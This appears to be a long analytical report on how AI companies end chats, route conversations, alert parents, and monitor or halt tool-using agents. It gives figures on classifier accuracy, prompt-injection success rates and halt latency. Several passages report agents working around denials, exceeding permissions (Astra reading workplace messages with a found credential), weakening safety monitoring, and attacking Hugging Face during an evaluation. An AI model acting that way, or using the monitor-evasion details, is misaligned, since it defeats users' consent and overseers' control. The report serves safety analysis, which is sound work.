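Anthropic and OpenAI block answers mainly because of what a user could do with them, so a single fact that is easy to look up matters little. Political censors often want to hide the single fact itself, so withdrawing an answer after the user has seen part of it works poorly for them. One sentence is enough to tell a reader that soldiers killed protesters in 1989, while a few sentences of a weapons recipe may be useless without the rest.

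Critics object that the rules treat political control as a form of safety. The East Asia Forum article calls the result a "stability tax" on Chinese AI, because language models are valuable for the open-ended conversation that the state wants to restrict. AIthropology Lab criticizes official campaigns against "inciting gender antagonism", arguing that the phrase equates women's demands with attacks on women and leaves the state and the platforms to judge between them. The commercial criticism is harder to sustain. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and others have competed successfully abroad, although many observers expected censorship to hold Chinese models back.

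The 5% limit on wrongful refusals doesn't address the critics' objection, because it measures whether a model replies, not whether the reply is informative. When DW asked DeepSeek four more questions about Taiwan in Chinese, the chatbot did not respond to three. It replied to the fourth, on Taiwan's political parties, with the slogan that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China, which would count as an answer under the test for permitted questions.

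## Conversations that the product ends or redirects

When DeepSeek's app withdraws an answer, the conversation stays open and the user can ask something else. Other measures apply to the whole conversation, and the product may close it, pass it to a different model or alert somebody outside it. Companies use these measures where danger builds up over many messages, which a check on single answers can easily miss. Conversations about suicide are the hardest case, because the person at risk is the user, and cutting them off may itself do harm.

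### Claude's way out of a chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. The model decides this itself, without an outside monitor. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude may end a chat if the user asks it to, or if the user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect the conversation. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

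The user can't send new messages in an ended conversation but can start another one immediately. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic kept this option so that people wouldn't lose long conversations they cared about.

Anthropic built this feature mainly to give the model a way out. The lock is so easy to get around that it would do little against a determined attacker. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, that is, whether its interests matter for their own sake, and it looks for precautions that are easy to take in case they do. In tests before release, Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. In simulations where it could end such conversations, it tended to do so.

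This is weak evidence about welfare, because Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse these requests, and successful training could explain the behaviour. But the precaution has almost no effect on users, so it doesn't need strong evidence to justify it. Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that the model kept chatting when the reporter tried to trigger it.

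As a safeguard, the feature has the same weakness as a refusal, because a user who has persuaded Claude to cooperate has probably also persuaded it not to end the conversation.

### Why long conversations are riskier

Microsoft used a much cruder limit in February 2023, when its new Bing chatbot gave some users hostile and bizarre replies in long sessions. The company said that very long chats could confuse the model, and limited users to five turns per chat and 50 per day. It began to raise the limits within days. The cap needed no classifier, and users could not bypass it by changing what they wrote, but it cut off harmless conversations at the same point as disturbing ones.

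OpenAI described a related problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, then give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules many messages later.

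The company didn't explain the cause in detail. One likely reason is that hundreds of earlier messages can make the model depart from the behaviour it learned in training. People who talk to a chatbot longest about their despair may therefore get its least reliable answers.

A separate classifier should help here. OpenAI already had classifiers that blocked responses about self-harm, with stricter settings for minors and logged-out users. But OpenAI said that some harmful content had got through, usually because the classifier rated it as less severe than it was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds.

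### What the Raine family says the monitoring recorded

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. Their allegations include unusually detailed figures for a monitor's output on one account.

According to Tech Policy Press, the suit says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The family's *First Amended Complaint* says the systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline.

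If the figures are right, even a rule that acted only on flags with at least 90% confidence would have applied 23 times, so low recall wasn't the main problem. The product seems to have lacked a rule that triggered a different kind of response after repeated flags. OpenAI's August statement describes human review for users who plan to harm others, but no equivalent for people who might harm themselves.

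Detection does seem to have failed for one image. Courthouse News reports the parents' claim that the last image Adam sent scored 0% for self-harm risk, although ChatGPT had months of context for it. A classifier that sees only a picture can rate it harmless even when the preceding messages would make it alarming.

The parents also argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations and chose not to. They claim the company already had the technology to do so and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that the amended complaint accuses OpenAI of relaxing its rules in the months before Adam's death so that ChatGPT would continue conversations about suicide instead of refusing outright.

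OpenAI denies liability. It says ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months and that he got around its safety features, according to All Global News' *ChatGPT and Suicide* (2025). Both sides' counts could be accurate. But the number of referrals is a poor measure of how well the safeguards worked, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline a hundred times and still do harm in the rest of the conversation. The claim that Adam got around the safeguards is also a weaker defence of the monitoring than of the model, because if the monitor flagged 377 messages, he hadn't hidden his distress from it.

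### Sending the conversation to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. A slower and more capable model makes sense for someone in distress, because the danger is a careless answer. The fallback in Claude Fable 5 works the opposite way, sending a flagged request to a weaker model because the danger is that the answer will be too useful.

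OpenAI also retrained the default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the retraining cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder, the share of responses about suicide that met the standards in a test rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%.

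OpenAI reported reliability of over 95% in long conversations, which is reassuring after the August statement, but the figure's meaning depends on whether OpenAI counted individual replies or whole conversations. If 5% of replies fail independently, about 92% of conversations with 50 sensitive replies will contain at least one failure, which is far worse than 5% of whole conversations failing. The figure also depends on the graders. In its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says that language models judged whether responses were unsafe, and a grader with the same blind spots as the model would miss the same mistakes.

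OpenAI later began to give ChatGPT safety summaries, which are short notes about possible dangers raised earlier. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the company reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, which matters because an error in a note can affect every later answer that relies on it.

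New models can also get worse at this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reported regressions in conversations about self-harm, which the company largely addressed through the system prompt, the instructions an app gives the model before a conversation begins. This kind of fix is quick and doesn't require retraining, but developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so they presumably don't get it unless they add similar instructions.

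### Telling a parent

OpenAI also responded by involving other people. It said in October 2025 that parents can't read a teenager's conversations by default, but may be notified if the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. It has since worked on a similar option for adults, who can choose someone to be notified when they may need support.

An invented example shows what the reviewers are for. Suppose that a million teenagers use the service in a month and 1,000 of them are in serious danger. A classifier that catches 90% of these, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. If each flag went straight to a parent, only about one alert in 12 would be right. Now add reviewers who dismiss 90% of the false flags but also, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones:

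| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Teenagers in danger with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 9,990 | 100 |
| Classifier and reviewers | 810 | 999 | 190 |

The reviewers spare about 9,000 families a serious scare but miss 90 more teenagers in danger. Review also takes time, and delay matters more in a crisis than in most kinds of moderation.

Alerts and stricter settings reach only the teenagers whom the company can identify, so OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) explains that the company automatically puts anyone it judges to be under 18 into the teen version of the product. An adult mistaken for a teenager has to confirm their age through an outside company. The teen version's other features include hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes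 of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). OpenAI also planned alerts about eating disorders.

Outside tests have found failures in these protections. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). The same week, Chakarian reported that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teens had failed to alert parents (*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026).

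A month later, the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Harm published results from conversations in which its researchers posed as children. It judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, and 82% when the researchers used simple bypasses. ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old, and parents almost never received a notification when the group thought they should have, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

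The 41% depends on which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as harmful, so it isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT harms real children. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's 91%, which came from a different test of an older model. The missing alerts are stronger evidence. It is hard to defend a threshold for contacting parents so high that almost nothing in a test like this one triggers an alert, even as a way to avoid false alarms.

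The group says "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once". No monitor can meet that standard without flagging nearly everyone. In the example above, finding the last 100 teenagers in danger would also mean alerting the parents of many thousands who were safe.

### New rules on violence and child exploitation

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such chats, it may pause the account. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the changes would begin within weeks, along with limits on what ChatGPT tells anyone about past mass attacks. When recent chats show warning signs, the model will also be more careful with information that someone could misuse.

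Anthropic tells Claude to stay in a conversation if the user may be about to hurt somebody. Under a new rule, OpenAI can close a conversation in which the user keeps returning to the idea of hurting somebody. A model that stays may calm the person down, but it may also feed an obsession. Which approach works better probably depends on the person and on how good the model is at calming people, and neither company has published a comparison.

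In the same announcement, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and updated every six months after that. So far it has given only one number, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo, in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), points out that the company gave no baseline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't define the warning signs or give the number of chats ChatGPT has ended. Without a definition, a crime novelist or someone frightened of a violent former partner can't tell whether their conversations are at risk.

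In November, OpenAI introduced a firmer measure for people who try to find child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT interrupts the attempt with a warning that explains the consequences and tells the user where to find help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

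Stopping is easier to justify here than in a conversation about suicide, because the main victims are other people and continuing has no legitimate purpose. OpenAI still leaves the person a way to get help when the product ends the exchange.

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* also announced an image classifier, free to approved organisations. In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI said this made flagged images about twice as likely to contain abuse. It does not report what share of flagged images contained abuse, but reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

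### Whether to stop the conversation

The Raine family's lawsuit asks that OpenAI automatically end conversations when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, and that it require age verification and parental consent, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Their strongest argument is that another supportive reply from the same model is a poor response if, as in their account of the case, the model becomes less reliable as a conversation grows and a monitor has already flagged hundreds of messages.

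The argument against ending the conversation is that a person in crisis may have told nobody else. They could feel rejected again and hide their feelings the next time. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation when someone is at imminent risk, which is consistent with this concern. Forcing a chat to end may also achieve little if the user can open a new one with no record of the last.

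The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the family's demand concerns discussion of suicide methods, and a product can refuse to discuss those without ending its contact with the person. A monitor could block the dangerous reply, show a hotline number instead and keep the chat open for other subjects. It could also send the case to a human reviewer after a certain number of flags. This would answer most of the family's complaint about inaction, but it wouldn't satisfy people who think a chatbot shouldn't counsel a suicidal teenager at all.

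eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes that letting human moderators read chats for signs of distress would raise privacy issues. In August 2025, OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. People may confide in a chatbot because no human is listening, and some would stop if they knew a stranger might read their chats. Alerting parents could also put a teenager in more danger if the parents are causing the distress. But complete privacy would rule out the help that the Raines say their son needed, so some review of the most serious cases seems justified, especially for minors.

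### What happens to the people afterwards

There is very little evidence about what happens to users, though it could settle much of this argument. OpenAI's percentages measure whether a reply met the company's standards, and the outside tests used simulated children, so neither can show whether a real person called a hotline, felt worse or survived. The lawsuits describe real deaths, but they are individual cases chosen because they ended terribly. They can show that a safeguard failed, but not how often it fails or how many people it helped.

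Some of the missing figures would be easy for a company to collect. OpenAI could measure how often users open a crisis link, how long reviewers take to send an alert, and how many people start a new chat on the same subject within minutes of a conversation being ended. It could ask parents whether an alert was correct. It could also test different crisis messages on randomly chosen groups. Outside researchers have already evaluated a trial of the messages meant to deter people from seeking abuse material, so experiments on sensitive subjects are possible.

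Measuring whether an intervention prevents suicide is much harder than measuring how often a model's replies are acceptable. Deaths are rare, companies usually don't learn of them, and a trial could not ethically leave half of the people in crisis without help. A more realistic study would compare two plausible forms of help, such as a hotline number and a direct offer to connect the user with a counsellor, and follow up with people who agree to take part. Participants may differ from users who decline, but researchers would still learn more about users from these imperfect results than from measuring acceptable replies again.

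## Stopping agents that act through tools

Unlike a model that only replies in a conversation, an agent changes things outside it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo those changes. If a monitor halts an agent halfway through emailing a customer list, the halt doesn't retract the emails already sent. The user still has to return anything the agent bought, and a deleted file is gone unless someone kept a copy. A halt can also leave the user worse off than if the agent had never started. For example, an agent moving a hotel booking to another week might cancel the old room and be stopped before it reserves the new one, leaving the user with no room.

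The timing of a check therefore matters as much as its accuracy. As with streamed text, checking before each action causes delay, while a check that runs alongside the agent may come too late, though it can cover the agent's whole run. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early agent that used a web browser, describes ranking actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they would be to reverse. OpenAI required more oversight for steps such as making payments, sending emails and deleting calendar events.

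### Asking the user first

ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025 with two controls that rely on the user to supervise it. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase. The user can then review its work so far and approve, correct or redirect it. The other control, watch mode, starts when the agent uses its visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as an email or bank account. The system then pauses the agent whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

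Confirmation is trained behaviour, so it fails if the model doesn't ask the user. Watch mode doesn't depend on the model asking, but it can only detect whether the user is there, not whether they are paying attention.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked the user before 91.0% of the actions that required confirmation. If that rate applied independently to each action, a task with five such actions would have a 38% chance of including at least one the user never approved. OpenAI says the true confirmation rate is higher, because many apparent failures were errors in the test. Among the most serious actions, the agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

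Those near-perfect scores probably depend on how clear the test cases were. For Astra, OpenAI built deliberately confusing office tasks, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when the agent must stop and ask:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
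|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model but a small one to Astra, which had already learned to be more careful. Astra still made some unauthorised transactions with the policy in place.

Asking the user for permission also achieves little if the user approves everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one of its permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the study probably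 exaggerates how careless people are. But that doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, which suggests that frequent requests wear people down.

### Reviewing an action before it runs

OpenAI and Anthropic now let a second model answer most of these requests. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run commands without internet access. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review switched on, the request goes to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user. OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review* says the reviewer sees the conversation, the relevant tool calls and the exact action proposed, but not the first agent's private reasoning.

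Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

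Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. The reduction depends on leaving 93% of actions unreviewed, so the sandbox alone has to make those actions safe.

On synthetic test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent went too far by itself, for instance by doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by three types of prompt injection attack, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The rate falls to 90.2% when other types are included, such as destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious.

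An outside test suggests a smaller benefit. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, found that prompt injections succeeded in 19.0% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. Some attacks may have used actions that didn't need approval, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Against Claude models, 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode, Anthropic's equivalent, and none of 720 succeeded with it, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves.

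Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on the agent's actions. Reading files and editing within the project need no review, while most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. A quick first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A second pass, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the second pass also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

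In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Judging permission is harder than recognising a dangerous command because it depends on what the user meant.

Auto mode did better in the experiment with paid testers, where it blocked 89.0% of the planted commands (937 of 1,053). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share caught to just 89.6% while keeping all the interruptions. This strongly supports replacing routine approvals but gives little reason to remove people from important decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default for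 new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

### What an agent does after a denial

With a false positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier has about a 55% chance of wrongly blocking at least one of 200 harmless actions, if its errors are independent. Ending the run at every block would make long tasks impractical, so both products give the agent the reason for the block and let it look for a safer way. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if nobody is there to ask. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

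Auto-review works only if the agent accepts its denials. OpenAI tested this by starting each run just after Auto-review had rejected an action. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the decision in 95% of runs and tried something similar in nearly all the others. In a slightly revised version of the test, Sol accepted 92.7% of denials and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 95.7%. Astra accepted every denial in both versions. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned the answers in training, but its perfect score doesn't guarantee that it will behave the same way elsewhere.

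The models were much more likely to try to work around a barrier when it was an ordinary warning or error message, such as "access denied". GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards. The difference may come partly from the wording, because Auto-review explicitly instructs the agent not to pursue the same result by other means. An error message doesn't make clear whether somebody meant to forbid the action or the software failed.

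### Monitors that read the whole run

Some problems become visible only over several steps. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file for one task and to edit a shared document for another, but not to copy information from the first into the second. OpenAI tested this with dots, its always-on agents, by giving them a series of related tasks with changing permissions. The agents committed moderately serious breaches in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but the increase suggests that agents lose track of what they are allowed to do as the number of tasks grows.

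OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company's monitoring for unauthorised behaviour covers "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. Inference means running a trained model. Unlike OpenAI's misuse monitors for biology and hacking, this system looks for actions the user didn't ask for, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes, and it can pause or end the run. It doesn't hold up each action, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system intervenes.

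The monitor also can't stop everything it reads. Some developers send each API request separately, without an identifier that links it to earlier ones. OpenAI still checks these requests and can send the customer an alert, but it can't assemble them into a complete run or pause the agent automatically. One older interface has no such monitoring, though this may matter little because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time.

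OpenAI hasn't reported this monitor's recall or false positive rate in live external use. The closest figures come from a simulation in which Astra took the next turn in 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of those turns for serious unauthorised behaviour, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra used a credential it had found to read workplace messages without asking. The comparison is good evidence that Astra oversteps less than Sol, but it doesn't measure how many serious actions the monitor missed.

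The monitor may not catch everything. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. It also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What the 20% covers

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) gives the best-known estimate of the computing overhead of this monitoring, roughly 20% of the inference computing that OpenAI monitors. If running the agents in an experiment takes 1,000 hours of chip time, monitoring them takes about 200 more. The percentage doesn't apply to the computing that updates a model's weights during training, or to the company's computing as a whole.

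The monitoring covered two groups of work at that point:

- reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol
- since 7 August, all other use of Astra with tools as well

All of the Astra work was internal, because OpenAI didn't release the model until September. The 20% estimate therefore covers research and internal use. For the public product, OpenAI has said only that monitoring takes significant computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company won't bill customers for the new system.

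Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous content add only about 1% overhead, but they do a narrower job. OpenAI's system starts similarly, with classifiers that read the model's activations at every token. It then passes possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing than the last, which examine the agent's reasoning and the full sequence of its actions. OpenAI says the overhead varies widely between types of work, so 20% may be a poor estimate for another company.

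### Would the safeguards have prevented the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its models attacked Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July. OpenAI later said it believed the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), those safeguards were off as part of the testing procedure.

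OpenAI bases the claim on what it calls "retrospective testing". In the statement, the company doesn't describe the tests, say how many it ran, or identify which safeguard would have stopped the agents and when. If the tests used recorded runs, they would also have the same weakness as OpenAI's simulation for o3, because a recording can't show what an agent might try next after being blocked.

The claim is still plausible because the evaluation asked the agents to develop exploits, which GPT-5.6 Sol rarely manages with the standard safeguards on. The safeguards might therefore have stopped the assigned work before the agents reached Hugging Face.

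That would protect the public, but it wouldn't show that the safeguards could stop an agent that oversteps during a permitted task. It also offers little reassurance about research, because developers switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore need other protections, such as stronger isolation and the internal monitoring that OpenAI has since extended to them.

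### Detection, decision and halt

The time it takes to stop an agent depends on how quickly the monitor detects the problem and raises an alert, somebody decides what to do, and the system halts the run. For its internal work, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they establish within the next 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has said it can halt research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision.

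Suppose that an agent takes one action every ten seconds, that the alert arrives ten minutes after the first harmful action, and that staff need 20 minutes to decide:

| Stage | Time | Share of total | Further actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and alert | 10 minutes | 33% | 60 |
| Human decision | 20 minutes | 65% | 120 |
| Halt | 35 seconds | 2% | 3 or 4 |

The human decision causes most of the delay. Halving the decision time would prevent 60 actions, while an instant halt would prevent only three or four. If detection and decision each took the full 30 minutes, the agent could take about 360 actions before it stopped, and the halt would account for 1% of the delay. Detection may take longer than that, because OpenAI's first 30 minutes begin only once its system has noticed something. Claude Fable 5's safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt to build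 an exploit, which would add four and a half minutes at this pace.

The simplest improvement is to pause the agent first and decide afterwards, as OpenAI's external monitor can do. In the example, the agent would then take about 64 further actions instead of 184, and a false alarm would delay it by 20 minutes. Pausing is usually worth the delay for a coding task, though it is more expensive for a large training run that keeps thousands of chips busy. It doesn't help with a bank transfer, where the first harmful action does all the damage and only a check beforehand can prevent it.

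## Review after the response and action against accounts

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so even a monitor that follows an agent from start to finish can miss it, because it covers only one run. One request for an enthusiastic restaurant review is harmless, but 5,000 from the same account in one night probably mean somebody is selling fake reviews. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a similar pattern in hacking, where requests look like ordinary research one at a time but like an attack when read together.

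Companies therefore keep reviewing traffic after the answer has reached the user. Anthropic uses summaries for this, which help it detect operations such as click farms. It also tells the model that reviews the summaries to flag plainly harmful use that the list of harms doesn't describe. A classifier trained on fixed categories is more likely to miss such use.

### Claude's verdict on its own conversations

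Since June 2026, Anthropic has also asked Claude to assess each conversation itself. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that the system adds a short instruction after each response, and Claude replies with a verdict in five parts:

- a judgment on whether the user asked for something that could do harm
- the category of harm, if so
- a priority score, which tells staff how urgently a person should read the conversation
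- a note of whether Claude turned the request down
- a sentence giving the reason for the verdict

The user doesn't see this exchange, and Claude doesn't see it in later turns, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method.

The verdict needs little computing because the conversation is still in the KV cache, where a model stores its intermediate results for every token it has read. A separate classifier would have to process a 20,000-token conversation from the beginning. Claude has already processed the conversation, so it only has to process the instruction and its own short reply, perhaps 100 tokens in all. 凤凰网 reports that the extra computing is under 2% on real traffic, compared with an estimated 23.7% for Anthropic's first classifiers, which covered far fewer subjects.

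On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two models, not how much real misuse self-assessment finds. If 1,000 conversations were harmful and the stronger classifier found 800 of them, self-assessment would flag 624 of those 800, or 62% of all the harmful conversations. It might also flag some of the 200 that the classifier missed, but the published figures would count those correct flags as false positives.

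Claude's training makes the agreement harder to interpret. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos Preview read the full safety rules and wrote example verdicts, which Claude learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to its teacher's. A student model trained this way is likely to miss what its teacher misses, and if the classifier used for comparison resembles the teacher, the test won't reveal those errors.

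Two other results suggest that Claude learned more than a list of forbidden subjects. When the team removed all examples of hacking or fraud from the training data, recall on the missing subject hardly fell. Recall also rose steeply with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, again at a 1% false positive rate. If recall also depends on size in deployment, self-assessment works least well on smaller models, which some attackers have used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and nearly all of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the stronger Fable or Mythos.

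### Asking the model that was fooled

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a user who has persuaded Claude to give a harmful answer may also have persuaded it not to report that answer. A separate classifier has less context, but it was not part of the conversation.

Models often give harmful answers even when they can recognise the harm, so the objection isn't decisive. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests that it could identify as harmful, and Mistral Large more than half. In those cases, asking the model directly afterwards can get it to report the harm. This won't help when the user has given a false but convincing reason for the request, because Claude will probably still believe the reason when it writes the verdict. A future model that deceives its users could also lie in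 its verdicts, so the method is a poor check on the model's own conduct.

Self-assessment works poorly as a live block. In a test that 凤凰网 describes, using it to stop answers reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, since attackers who see a block can reword the request. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background. Like the safeguard on frontier AI development that the company first planned for Fable, it is hidden from users, but it leaves answers undamaged, including those given to attackers.

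Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. The examples in 凤凰网's report include more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, all from one API customer, and a group that used Claude Code to automate romance scams. It also recorded agents acting without their users' permission.

These finds are valuable, but they are weak evidence of the monitor's accuracy, because even a monitor with 1% recall would have raised about 1,000 flags on that one customer. A more likely explanation than high accuracy is that the older tools weren't designed to detect this material or weren't run on this traffic, and a broad check after every response caught what they missed.

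### From a flag to a person

Every night, the system groups the day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags to Anthropic's safety staff. Counting flags wouldn't work on its own because, at a false positive rate of 1%, a business with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about 100 flags. Someone with 20 harmless conversations a day would get three or more flags on only about one day in 1,000 if the errors were independent, but among a million such users, that would still be about 1,000 people a day. The priority score is meant to rank the few serious cases first.

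MagicSchool, whose AI tools are used by millions of teachers, has language models check its products' output for safety and quality. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the flags were correct at first, so staff would have had to read nearly 17,000 to find 100 real failures. The company then required repeated checks to agree unanimously, chose a suitable model for each check, and softened the criteria. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, so staff would need to read only about 200 to find 100 real failures.

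The new settings still caught every case in a set of egregious failures, but the company had generated that set artificially, and it doesn't show how many milder failures the softer criteria now miss. Missing some of those may be acceptable in a review queue if it means fewer false alarms, because a reviewer who finds that 99 of every 100 flags are false will soon stop reading carefully.

### Warnings, bans and appeals

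Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users, or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access, even if it only suspects a violation.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives these figures for January to June 2026:

| | Number | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 11.4 million | 100% |
| Appeals | 398,000 | 3.5% |
| Successful appeals | 42,000 | 0.4% |

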